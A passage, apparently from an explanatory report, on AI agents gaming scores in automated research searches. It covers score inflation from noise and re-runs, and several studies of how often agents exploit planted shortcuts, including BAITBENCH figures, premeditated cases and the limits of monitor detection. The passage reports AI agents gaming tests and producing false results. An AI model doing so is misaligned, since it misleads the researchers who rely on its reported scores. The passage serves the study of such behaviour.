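| 0 | 5 | 33 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 33.5 | 33 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 39 | 29 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 26 | 24 |

The last row shows the best score, but the method found there is worse than those in the two rows above it. More noise raises the winner's score and makes the search less likely to select a good method. This may have happened in the DiscoPOP search, where the top-scoring method did no better than DPO on held-out tests.

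Re-running a method adds to the inflation. If scores have noise of 5 points, the best of ten runs of the same method will average almost 8 points above the method's true score. The August study therefore counted deliberate re-runs as cheating, although each run on its own is a legitimate experiment.

Retesting the winner with new seeds and new questions removes this bias if the developer reports the result either way. Testing ten finalists and reporting only the best new score would bring some of the bias back. Retesting also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

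### How common gaming is

Case reports show that gaming happens, but not how often. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that studies AI risk, finds that many of this year's cases look deliberate and premeditated. An increase in reports could mean more gaming or more people looking for it.

Estimating how often agents game their scores requires a second measurement that they cannot influence. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares thousands of attempts with results on tasks that the agent could not access. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three small prediction tasks. Using a shortcut raised the public score but did not help on a hidden test set. On average, two AI judges found gaming in 57 percent of the runs by seven agents. The figure was still 54 percent in the half of the runs where the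 instructions warned against such shortcuts. Six of the seven agents usually showed that they had recognised the problem, for example by naming the shortcut.

These figures measure behaviour when bait is present, and they vary widely by task, with a rate of 82.5 percent on one and 16.3 percent on another. It is also debatable whether an agent is gaming when it uses a pattern in the data to get the highest public score and the instructions ask only for that score. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 76 percent of its runs in BAITBENCH but received 12 flags in 84 runs in PostTrainBench. Neither result is enough to predict how often it would game a search for a new loss function.

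The amount of gaming that goes unnoticed is even harder to estimate. The 39 cases in the August study include only those the monitor detected. If it catches 80 percent of cheating, the true number is about 49, and if it catches 20 percent, the number is 195, or 12 percent of all attempts. Rank and colleagues warn that their judge can both miss cheating and flag legitimate attempts. Published results are also biased, because a team that misses the gaming in its own search will report the result as a discovery. Sakana AI reported the CUDA Engineer's false speedups this way, and others discovered them because the company had released the kernels.
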